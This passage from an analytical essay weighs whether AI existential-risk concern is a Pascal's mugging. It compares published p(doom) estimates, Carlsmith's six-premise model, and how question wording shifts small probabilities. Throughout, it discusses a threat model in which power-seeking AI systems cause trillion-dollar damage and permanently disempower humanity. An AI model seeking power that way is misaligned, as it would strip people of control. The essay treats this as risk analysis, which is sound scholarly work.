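Some of the lowest answers may not deserve much weight. A forecaster who writes zero may mean only that the chance is too small to bother with, but a literal zero means that no evidence could ever change their mind, since zero multiplied by anything is still zero. One participant recalled a member of his group who said that humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another remembered people who gave an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030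 has also happened by 2050. But careless answers can also be too high, and nobody has shown that the nine superforecasters with the lowest estimates were less careful than the rest.

### What named skeptics have said

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the most quoted skeptic. In 2024 he said that AI was less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. Published lists often report this as "less than 0.01%", which is far too high. On Ord's figures for asteroids and comets, LeCun's comparison implies a probability of less than one in a million per century, or less than one in 150 million if he meant only the largest asteroids.

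LeCun's newer statement is less definite. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he now says that any guess is wild, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The superforecasters gave 4% for nuclear catastrophe and 0.074% for nuclear extinction, so his comparison could mean anything from a fraction of a percent downwards. It is consistent with the asteroid remark, since a one-in-a-million event is also a lot less likely than nuclear war. But if he thinks every guess is wild, he can hardly be confident that the chance is below one in a million.

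LeCun's stated reason is also too general to support a particular number. He told the BBC, as reported in Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*, that people who expect AI to take over are projecting human nature onto machines. That is a fair objection to anyone who assumes that AI will be ambitious in the way people are, but it doesn't address the main argument for concern, which is that a system with almost any goal could find power useful for reaching it.

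Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the methods behind current AI, often appears among the skeptics who decline to give a number. He once wrote that he found it hard to construct a realistic scenario of literal extinction, and in May 2025 he still thought outright doom vanishingly unlikely. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he gave a figure of "maybe 3%", about eight times the superforecasters' median. He had just watched the troubled launch of Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and concluded that a reckless and very powerful person might release an AI that nobody could control. The 3% may not refer only to extinction, since he ends by warning of "significant harm to the world".

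The size of the change suggests that "vanishingly unlikely" was never a precise estimate. If Marcus had meant one in a million, the launch would have had to be about 31,000 times more likely in a world heading for doom than in one that was not, and no product launch is that informative. If he had meant one in 1,000, it would have had to be only about 31 times more likely. People who describe a risk in phrases like this may not have decided which of the two they mean, although only the first is anywhere near Pascalian.

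A few critics have given even lower estimates. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0%. The software engineer Grady Booch compared it to the chance of all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner, a probability with more than a trillion trillion zeros after the decimal point. He presumably meant this as a joke or a figure of speech, because the chance that he has misunderstood something about AI is vastly larger.

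### Six premises multiplied together

The philosopher David Thorstad, of Vanderbilt University, has given a very low figure whose construction anyone can check. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. He was reviewing a report from Open Philanthropy, in which Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, had split the worry into six premises. In plain words, they are that by 2070:

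1. *Timelines.* It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans based on a good understanding of how power works.
2. *Incentives.* There will be strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. *Alignment difficulty.* It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
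4. *High-impact failures.* Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. *Disempowerment.* This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. *Catastrophe.* Losing power in this way will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The probability of disempowerment, for example, is the chance that it happens in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the six gives the chance that all the premises are true. Carlsmith's product was about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

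Open Philanthropy collected reviews from 12 people who gave their own probabilities, and later paid for reviews by 21 superforecasters, whose final medians date from May 2023:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.1% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 30% |
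| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.21% | 0.000022% |
| Overall figure given | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Their total is lower because they gave the last three lower probabilities, expecting people to contain the damage. Multiplying their first four figures still gives a 10% chance that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Their 40% for the last premise is partly a moral judgement about how bad human disempowerment would be, and skill at forecasting doesn't make them better judges of that.

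Thorstad's estimate was unusually low even among the skeptical reviewers. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave 0.5% overall and Ben Garfinkel 0.4%, almost the same as the tournament median. An anonymous computer scientist gave less than 0.001%, but may have misread the last premise. The median of the 12 reviewers was about 2.75%, but it is a poor guide to opinion in general because Open Philanthropy had approached some of them expecting them to disagree with the report in one direction or the other.

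### How much depends on two of Thorstad's premises

Thorstad's figures for timelines and catastrophe are close to Carlsmith's or higher. His low total comes mainly from alignment difficulty and disempowerment. The table below shows what happens to his product, which starts at one in 4.5 million, when we raise one of his values by one or by ten percentage points and leave the other five alone:

| Premise raised | Thorstad's value | Product after +1 point | Product after +10 points |
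|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 1 in 4.5 million | 1 in 4 million |
| Incentives | 20% | 1 in 4.3 million | 1 in 3 million |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.1% | 1 in 412,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 1 in 4.4 million | 1 in 3.4 million |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 216,000 |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 1 in 4.5 million | 1 in 4.4 million (at 100%) |
| All six | | 1 in 124,000 | 1 in 920 |

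Raising the probability for alignment difficulty from 0.1% to 1.1% is enough by itself to bring the overall estimate above one in a million. Raising every probability by ten percentage points gives 0.11%, almost the same as the invited skeptics' 0.12%. Ten points is a large change for someone who has said 0.1%, and Thorstad could reasonably refuse it. But few people can tell by introspection whether their credence in something is 0.1% or 1%, and here whether the result passes Lewis's test depends on that difference.

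If we keep Thorstad's other four values and replace only these two with the reviewing superforecasters' medians, 58% and 5%, the product is 0.13%. Nearly all the difference between his estimate and an ordinary skeptic's therefore comes from these two values.

Thorstad has defended the lower of them at length. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for concern needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with most goals. He examines the leading defences and concludes that none establishes the thesis in a strong enough form. Even if he is right, the thesis may still be true. Its defenders' failure to prove it should lower our confidence, but not all the way to one in 1,000. That would take positive evidence that advanced systems will not seek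 power.

In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad said that he holds arguments about AI risk to the standard of peer-reviewed papers and is reluctant to respond to forum posts. This is a sensible way to decide what to write about but a poor guide to probability, because an idea can be correct even if philosophers have not yet written it up properly.

### Whether long chains push estimates down

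One objection to Carlsmith's method is that multiplying a long series of guesses almost always gives a small number. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, and ten give 11%, even though the forecaster thought each one likely. People sometimes call this the multiple-stage fallacy. The best-known example is Nate Silver's 2015 suggestion that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver treated the race as six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each.

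Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a long chain of probabilities themselves in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), and ask whether doing so is a trick. They concede that accepting such a structure nearly guarantees a small probability. They think Silver probably went wrong in the conditioning. If a candidate survives five stages, the forecaster has underestimated him, and his chance at the sixth should be higher than 50%. If Trump had a 50% chance at the first stage and 80% at each of the other five, his overall chance would have been 16%.

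The same mistake could matter a great deal in Thorstad's chain. Suppose he gave a one-in-800 chance to a view of AI on which alignment difficulty and disempowerment each have Carlsmith's probability of 40%. That view would contribute 0.05 percentage points, half of his 0.1% for alignment difficulty. If alignment did turn out to be difficult, there would be an even chance that this view was right, and his figure for disempowerment should be about 20% instead of 0.5%. His product would rise fortyfold, to about one in 112,000. He may have considered this and rejected it. But anyone who puts a premise at 0.1% should ask what the world would be like if it were true, because that world is probably more dangerous than the one they had been imagining.

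Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that figure much too low. He thinks it more natural to ask what humanity must get right to survive, in which case multiplying probabilities lowers the chance of survival rather than the chance of catastrophe. His own estimate multiplies only three factors, 85%, 95% and 95%, to get a risk of at least about 77%. Daniel Kokotajlo multiplied his probabilities for all six of Carlsmith's premises and got 44%, but gave 65% overall because he distrusted the method.

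The superforecasters' median estimates for the six premises multiply to 0.21%, but they gave 1% for the chance of all six together. Part of the gap arises because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the individual forecasters' products. The rest suggests that estimating the premises separately also led this group to a lower number than they believed.

Chains can also make estimates too high, if the forecaster leaves out a step that the disaster requires. Neel Nanda, another of the reviewers, wanted a separate premise about warning shots, smaller disasters that would frighten people into acting in time. A forecaster who thought warning shots had a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe, but forgot about them when judging the other premises, would get an estimate twice as high as it should be. The same objection applies to Soares's three factors, because each has to cover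 many things that could go well. So the number of steps is not a reliable sign of bias in either direction, because the bias depends on whether the forecaster thought about everything each step includes.

Leaving out an entire route to disaster is a different error, and it always makes the total too low. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the probability of an existential outcome as the probability that it happens through the catastrophe under study plus the probability that it happens some other way, such as a slow and permanent loss of human control without any single disaster. Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave 30% for its chain of premises but 35 to 40% for existential catastrophe from AI by any route. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit his premises.

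Thorstad's estimate of one in five million covers only misaligned power-seeking, and the risks it leaves out could be much larger. If someone also thought there was a one-in-100,000 chance that people would deliberately use AI to cause an existential catastrophe, their total would be about 50 times as high. Critics who quote 0.00002% as the chance of doom from AI are therefore assuming that every other route is at least as improbable as misaligned power-seeking.

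A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* objected that a 5% estimate amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed like a lot. By the same measure, Thorstad is 99.99998% confident. Such high confidence can be justified, since we are all at least that sure that the Moon will not crash into the Earth this year, but it requires a very strong reason.

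### What would make a low estimate credible

Four tests seem reasonable for any estimate far below the usual range. The forecaster should have explained their reasoning so that others can check it, and should have a good record on related questions. There should be some evidence that the forecaster can tell very small probabilities apart. The estimate should also allow for the possibility that the reasoning is wrong.

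Thorstad and the invited skeptics do better on the reasoning test than most people on either side. LeCun has given a reason, but not one that leads to a number. Even some people who give high figures admit they have no real method. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk at 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess, according to Axios.

Superforecasters clearly have a better forecasting record than Thorstad or LeCun, though only on short-range questions. Thorstad and LeCun are respected scholars, but they aren't known for forecasting.

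No one passes the calibration test on rare events. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that forecasts can be calibrated in this sense and still be unreliable about extreme outcomes. Checking small probabilities also takes many forecasts. To be 95% sure that events a forecaster puts at 0.38% don't happen more often than that, we would need about 790 separate forecasts at that probability, with none of the events happening. For one in a million we would need about three million, and for Thorstad's figure about 15 million. Someone who made ten forecasts a day could finish the 0.38% test within three months, but the one-in-a-million test would take about 820 years.

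People can have good grounds for a figure like one in a million, as they do with asteroid impacts. Geologists can count craters that formed over hundreds of millions of years, and astronomers have tracked most of the largest asteroids. Nobody has a comparable record of civilisations that built advanced AI.

The test that matters most here is room for error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), consider a report that puts some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is really the probability if the report's argument is sound, and the chance that it contains a critical flaw may be much larger than one in a billion. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then:

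P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe if it is, that possibility alone adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. If Thorstad allowed a 1% chance of a serious flaw in his reasoning, and a 0.1% risk of catastrophe if there were one, his estimate would rise from one in five million to about one in 100,000. To keep it below one in a million with the same 0.1% risk, he would need to be more than 99.9% sure that his reasoning had no serious flaw.

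This argument doesn't make every silly risk worth taking seriously, because the formula depends on how likely the event would be if our reasoning failed. We might be wrong about magic, but a mistake in our case against the mugger would still give us no reason to believe in his. If the case against AI risk contained a mistake, we would be left with an event that many people who have studied it think has a chance of at least 1%.

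The table applies the four tests to the main estimates:

| Estimate | Reasons stated | Forecasting record | Tested on rare events | Room for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters who answered zero | Partly | Short-range only | No | None |
| Superforecasters below one in a million | Partly | Short-range only | No | Very little |
| Thorstad, one in five million | Yes | Scholar, not forecaster | No | Very little |
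| LeCun, less likely than an asteroid | Briefly | Scholar, not forecaster | No | Very little |
| Invited skeptics, 0.12% | Yes | Mostly short-range | No | Yes |
| Reviewing superforecasters, 1% | Yes | Short-range only | No | Yes |
| Marcus, 3% | Yes | Scholar, not forecaster | No | Yes |

The invited skeptics' 0.12% is the lowest reasonably good estimate in the table. Someone would reach it by giving a 12% chance that their doubts were mistaken and a 1% chance of catastrophe if they were. None of the estimates below one in a million allows for an ordinary degree of human error.

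The room-for-error test lowers very high estimates for the same reason that it raises very low ones, so it doesn't only favour defenders of the reply. Axios reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, which leaves one chance in 10,000 that he has misjudged the problem or that people will solve it. That is about as hard to defend as Thorstad's figure. A well-tested theory of what advanced AI systems can and cannot do could still justify a very low estimate, just as physics lets us dismiss a perpetual motion machine, but no such theory exists yet.

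## How the wording of a question changes small probabilities

Most of the estimates in this debate are percentages because researchers asked for percentages. The format of the question can greatly change the answer. In a survey of the public that ran alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, then asked the same people again in a different format. Their median answer fell from 2% to one in 30 million. A probability of 2% is above every proposed Pascalian threshold, while one in 30 million is below all of them except Monton's.

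### The experiment with the public

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates, most of them from the UK and the US, as Williams notes. The first survey asked for percentages, and the public's answers looked sensible because they fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The public gave AI extinction a 2% chance, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, and extinction from any cause a 5% chance, compared with 1% and 6%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his first thought was that the institute could have skipped the tournament and asked random people on the internet.

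The institute then returned to the same sample, showed people ten events with known probabilities, and asked them to fill in X in the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, with examples | Fall |
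|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| AI extinction | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Some accounts compare the 5% with the one in 30 million, but those figures answer different questions. By the answers to the second survey, AI extinction is a hundred times less likely than a given person's death by lightning. Yet people's estimates of AI extinction relative to extinction from any cause hardly changed, going from two-fifths as likely in the first survey to half as likely in the second.

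The Forecasting Research Institute changed both the answer format and the examples, so either could have caused the fall. Commenters on its announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One suspected the examples, since people may give very small answers after reading a list of very rare events. Another suspected the odds format, because 0.1% sounds low but one in a thousand sounds high, so a person who means "possible, but extremely unlikely" may write very different numbers in the two formats. The first commenter proposed separating the two effects by showing one group the lightning and newborn examples as percentages, and asking another group for odds after everyday examples such as the roll of a die.

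There is some evidence that a chance feels larger when written as odds. Savadori (2025) ran ten experiments on a well-established bias, in which people judge a chance given as "1 in X" to be larger than the same chance given with bigger numbers, so that 1 in 50 seems larger than 20 in 1,000. Someone with this bias would have to write a smaller probability in the 1-in-X format to express the same degree of doubt. But Savadori compared two kinds of ratio, not ratios with percentages, and such a bias is unlikely to explain much of a 600,000-fold fall.

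The second answers also look too low. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies roughly a one-in-13,000 chance of dying out over 78 years. Humans are more numerous and widespread than a typical mammal, but a one-in-15-million chance of extinction would make us more than a thousand times safer, even counting the risks from nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. This does not show that the original 5% was right.

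### What people meant by one in 30 million

The institute asked the public again, using a list that left out the lowest example. Karger says that several people chose the lowest number on whatever list they received, so they gave higher estimates when the list stopped at a higher probability.

Karger thinks people who write down a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. He mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer she was an optimist about AI extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

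Respondents who chose the lowest number on the list may have had no clear view, or they may have meant that AI extinction is about as unlikely as anything gets. Surveys about the size of minorities are similarly hard to interpret. Respondents to a YouGov survey guessed, on average, that about one in five Americans was transgender, when the true share is around 1%. *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) argues that hardly anyone believes the figure of one in five. People who don't know a percentage tend to guess nearer the middle of the scale, and for a small group such guesses are almost always far too high.

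The 2% may also reflect how easily people can imagine an AI catastrophe. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors gave more weight to a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match. Films have made a machine takeover very easy to imagine. The 2% may also reflect how bad the outcome would be. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) challenges the textbook view that people overestimate rare events, on the grounds that psychologists have often mistaken a reaction to the size of a harm for an error about its probability.

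Asking people what they would do could help to separate these explanations. Karger wonders whether people's views about action change when a new format changes their numbers. Anyone who meant both numbers literally should be willing to spend far less on prevention when their estimate is 600,000 times lower. If they wanted to spend the same amount both times, at least one of the numbers was not what they believed.

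### Whether superforecasters and experts would do the same

Defenders of the reply don't usually quote the public's estimates, so what matters for them is whether the superforecasters' 0.38% would also fall sharply if the institute asked for odds. As of September 2024, the institute had not tested this. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, said that the size of the public's shift had surprised the whole team, but that the wording had probably affected tournament participants less, because most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities.

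Both points are plausible, but a smaller effect could still matter. Another commenter replied that even if the format shifted superforecasters' estimates by only three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), it would change the risk estimates enormously. A fall of that size would reduce 0.38% to about one in 263,000. The table shows how far the skeptical medians would have to fall to reach three of the proposed thresholds, and compares those falls with the public's fall of about 5.8 orders of magnitude for AI extinction.

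| Threshold | Fall needed from 0.38% | As a share of the public's fall | Fall needed from 0.12% | As a share of the public's fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 38-fold | 27% | 12-fold | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 (Daniel Bernoulli) | 380-fold | 45% | 120-fold | 36% |
| 1 in a million (Lewis) | 3,800-fold | 62% | 1,200-fold | 53% |

Superforecasters' median would fall below one in a million only if they were more than half as sensitive to the format as the public, meaning that the format shifted their median by more than half as many factors of ten. That seems unlikely for people who work with probabilities regularly. Their median would fall below Buffon's one in 10,000 with only about a quarter of the public's sensitivity, which is much easier to believe.

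Answering in percentages does not seem to have kept the superforecasters from giving very small numbers. Their median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, and about nine of them gave a probability below one in five million for 2100. Forecasters who give 0.0001% for one date and 0.38% for another are probably not just choosing the lowest number that comes to mind.

Even so, superforecasters' skill with such small probabilities is largely untested. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments in which superforecasters became known used questions that the organisers expected to have a 10% to 90% chance of a "yes". The organisers avoided easier questions because almost everyone would have got them right. Tetlock, who led that research, and his colleagues say that nobody has tested whether the methods work for extreme risks, and that there are good statistical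 reasons to expect the methods' gains in accuracy to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. They don't know at what probability this happens. It could be one in 100 or one in 100,000, and an estimate of 0.38% is between the two.

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and his colleagues found that forecasts lose accuracy when analysts replace exact percentages with words or a few broad categories. He told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which studies the risk of mass atrocities, that precision helped especially with very rare events. So good forecasters can usefully distinguish between small probabilities. But "very rare" in geopolitical tournaments probably means around 1% rather than one in a million.

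The form of a question can affect the answers even of people with experience in forecasting or AI. In a survey for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), some AI researchers gave the year by which a milestone would have a certain probability, while others gave the probability that it would happen by a certain year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the answers did not agree. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) found that forecasts differed in shape depending on whether people entered them on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. Forecasters also gave some probability to near-impossible outcomes, and the study recommends comparing a platform that forbids answers of zero with one that allows them.

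### Earlier estimates on the question sheet

The tournament's background material on AI extinction also gave participants the figures from seven earlier forecasts and surveys, which were 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Four of the seven were 5%. People tend to give answers close to a figure they have just seen, which psychologists call *anchoring*, and a commenter on the results suspected that this explained why the AI experts gave answers of a similar size.

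Participants thought the earlier estimates had some influence. One, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, thought many people had treated Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar figure as the extreme "doomer" position and had not wanted to go higher. Another recalled that perhaps an eighth of his group had copied Carlsmith's chain of premises and filled in their own numbers. The earlier estimates may therefore have lowered some answers and raised others.

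The superforecasters are a counterexample, since they had the same list and gave a median 13 times lower than its most common figure, 5%. Karger reports that their median for AI extinction fell from 0.5% before any discussion to 0.38% at the end, while the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. If the list had strongly influenced participants, four months of thinking should not have moved both groups further from 5%, or at least not the superforecasters.

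The superforecasters may still have been anchored, because a person can move a long way from a high number but stop too soon. Someone who would otherwise have said one in 100,000 might have settled on one in 300 after reading that most earlier estimates were 5% or more. The superforecasters' initial estimate of 0.5% is also midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the 0.05% and the 5% on the list. That may be a coincidence, but the only way to rule out the list's influence is to ask similar people who have not seen it.

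### What the reply loses

The reply depends on 0.38% being what skeptics believe, and the experiment with the public casts doubt on that. If skeptics gave that figure partly because they were asked for percentages and shown a list of earlier estimates, it can't by itself show that they reject a Pascalian probability. Some of them might have answered one in a million if asked for odds.

A commenter on the institute's plan to *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suspects that people say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% much more often than the reverse, because they hardly ever think about events that rare. That would count against treating the lower answer as if it were the higher one, which seems the cautious choice if forecasters can't tell the two apart. If the commenter is right, the median superforecaster's real view is more likely to be below 0.38%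 than above it.

However, critics can't just replace 0.38% with one in 30 million. The lower figure came from people who had said 2% in the first survey, and the follow-up suggests that it depended on which examples they saw. It is very weak evidence of what superforecasters think, and even weaker evidence about AI. Defenders still have evidence that does not depend on the question's format, such as the reasons the invited skeptics gave and their remarks that even a 1% risk is high. But that evidence is about particular people who explained themselves, whereas the usual reply relies on a median alone.

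### A test with known answers

The effect of a question's format is easier to study than the risk of AI catastrophe, because the true frequency of many other rare events is known. Karger suggests asking people for the chance that someone dies from lightning, a bee sting or a falling fridge, and checking which format produces the most accurate answers. Researchers can draw many more questions from public records. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, puts an American's yearly risk of death at one in 3.5 million for terrorist attacks, one in 8 million for floods and one in 9 million for earthquakes.

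The test should randomly assign superforecasters and AI experts to four groups. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds, and one group in each pair would first see a list of rare events. Everyone would then estimate several dozen known frequencies, from about one in 100 to one in 100 million, without looking them up, followed by the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Participants could also choose an order of magnitude before giving a more precise estimate, as the commenter on the institute's plan suggests.

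The scoring would have to count errors in factors of ten. On the usual Brier score, putting the yearly risk of dying in a flood at 1% does almost as well as putting it at one in 8 million, since both have an expected score very close to zero. Yet the first answer is off by nearly five factors of ten. Comparing answers with a known frequency also avoids the millions of forecasts needed to check one-in-a-million forecasts against single events.

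If superforecasters were accurate when answering in percentages and gave a similar figure for AI in every group, defenders could quote 0.38% with much more confidence. If they were accurate only when answering in odds, and their odds for AI were around one in a million, the reply would lose its main support. If they were wrong by factors of hundreds in every format, neither side should rely on their number.

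Pavel Atanasov, a psychologist who works with Karger, was already leading a large experiment of this general kind in 2024. Karger said some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part and he did not know whether the result would last.

Even a clear result might not apply to AI catastrophe, because estimating how many people die in floods is different from forecasting something that has never happened. Old forecasts of rare political events come somewhat closer. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. These events had few precedents and their outcomes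 are now known, but they were still far more common than one in a million.

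## The chance of catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

Even if the 0.38% estimate were perfectly reliable, it would only be the probability that AI causes human extinction. Thornley objects that a mugging depends on a different probability, that of preventing the catastrophe. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026), a forum post from April 2026, illustrates this with a story.

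In one thought experiment, God will toss a coin at the end of time. If it lands heads, everyone goes to heaven, and if it lands tails, everyone goes to hell. A stranger in a dark alley says he will make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a bajillion, but he points out that the coin will settle the fate of ten bajillion people. When you say this sounds like Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. But the chance that giving him your wallet would prevent hell is still at most one in a bajillion.

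The stranger is right about the 50%, but that is no reason to pay, because handing over the wallet would almost certainly change nothing. The offer would be just as bad without God in the story, if the stranger claimed he could divert an asteroid that had a 50% chance of hitting the Earth.

Whether the case for reducing AI risk is Pascalian depends on the *difference-making probability*, the chance that a given action, person or programme prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Defenders who answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by quoting p(doom), the *baseline probability* of catastrophe, are citing the wrong probability.

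The baseline still matters because the difference-making probability can't be higher than it. An attempt can only prevent an extinction that would otherwise have happened. If the baseline were one in a quadrillion, every attempt to reduce it would be Pascalian. A baseline of 0.38% removes that objection, but it doesn't show that any particular attempt has a reasonable chance of making a difference.

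### From the baseline to one person

Three numbers connect the two probabilities:

difference-making probability = baseline × share of the risk removed × actor's share of that removal

Suppose, for illustration, that a safety programme removes 1% of the risk of AI extinction. Among a million possible worlds that all fit the present evidence, the superforecasters' median estimate implies that AI kills everyone in 3,800 without the programme and 3,762 with it. The programme therefore prevents extinction by AI in 38 worlds out of a million, or about one in 26,000.

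If 10,000 people contribute equally, each has a share of 3.8 in a billion, or one in 263 million. That is far below Lewis's cut-off of one in a million. Yet about eight billion people are alive, so each contributor saves about 30 of them in expectation. The table repeats the calculation for the invited skeptics' 0.12% and the AI researchers' 5%:

| Baseline | Whole programme | One of 100 contributors | One of 10,000 contributors | Expected lives saved by each of the 10,000 |
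|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 8.3 million | 1 in 833 million | 10 |
| 0.38% | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 263 million | 30 |
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20 million | 400 |

(The last column treats every catastrophe as the death of everyone. The 0.12% and the 5% also cover outcomes that some people would survive, so those two rows overstate the lives saved.)

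Using the highest baseline instead of the lowest multiplies the probability of preventing extinction by about 42, while considering one of the programme's 10,000 contributors instead of the whole programme divides it by 10,000. In this example, then, the choice between assessing the programme and assessing one contributor matters far more than the dispute between skeptics and AI researchers. Even if extinction were certain without the programme, each contributor's share of the reduction in probability would be one in a million. If the 10,000 people removed all of a 0.38% risk instead of 1% of it, each would still have a share of only about one in 2.6 million.

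Dividing equally gives an average, and the true figure for one person can be higher or lower. If a vote ends 2–1, both voters on the winning side cast a deciding vote, so their shares add up to more than one. If the programme needs all 10,000 of its contributors to succeed, each has the full one-in-26,000 chance of making the difference, but if it could easily succeed without any one of them, each has almost no chance.

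### Votes also divide into tiny chances

Lewis answers this kind of objection by arguing that a vote also has a tiny chance of mattering, yet voting doesn't seem Pascalian. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated this chance as of a week before the 2008 US presidential election. They multiplied the probability that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the probability that the vote there would be tied in that case. The chance was about one in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and one in 60 million for the average voter. The average voter's chance was only about four times that of a contributor in the 0.38% row.

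A one-in-60-million chance of deciding an election can be worth an hour of queuing to a voter who cares about other people. If the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, or $30 billion in all, that chance is worth $500.

Toby Ord has a proof that the same holds for electorates of any size, which the statistician Andrew Gelman discusses in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024). Ord assumes that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. In an election without an electoral college, the chance of casting the deciding vote is then at least twice the underdog's chance of winning, divided by the number of voters. With 100 million voters and an underdog who has a 20% chance of winning, that is one in 250 million. Doubling the electorate halves this bound but doubles the number of people who benefit, so the expected benefit stays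 about the same. Someone who ignored chances below one in a million would therefore vote for a mayor but not in a national election, even if both votes did equal good in expectation.

Derek Parfit (1981) made the same point about accidents. He allowed that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but most people don't believe a nuclear engineer should ignore the same chance of killing a million.

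The voting comparison has several weaknesses. People may vote out of duty or loyalty, and Gelman doesn't think calculations like his explain why people vote, so the popularity of voting is poor evidence that people accept one-in-60-million chances. A vote can also have an effect without deciding the election, since the size of a majority influences what politicians do next. And voting takes an hour, whereas working on AI safety may take a career. A commenter on Thornley's post asked how large the chance must be to justify a whole career and not just small precautions such as wearing a seatbelt.

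A contributor to AI safety should also trust the 3.8 in a billion much less than a voter should trust one in 60 million. Election forecasters can fit their models to polls and past results, but nobody has data on how much of the extinction risk a safety programme removes. A commenter on Lewis's essay proposed that a tiny probability is Pascalian only if it lacks solid support, so a well-founded one-in-a-trillion chance of stopping an asteroid would be fine to act on. Lewis preferred to lower a poorly supported estimate, perhaps by several factors of ten, and then take the result at face value.

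Repetition doesn't explain the difference, since someone who votes in 15 presidential elections, with a one-in-60-million chance of deciding each, has only about a one-in-four-million chance of ever deciding one. The comparison with voting shows that a tiny individual chance of making a difference isn't enough to make something a Pascal's mugging, but it doesn't show that a tiny and poorly supported chance justifies devoting one's life to a cause.

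### Judging the whole effort

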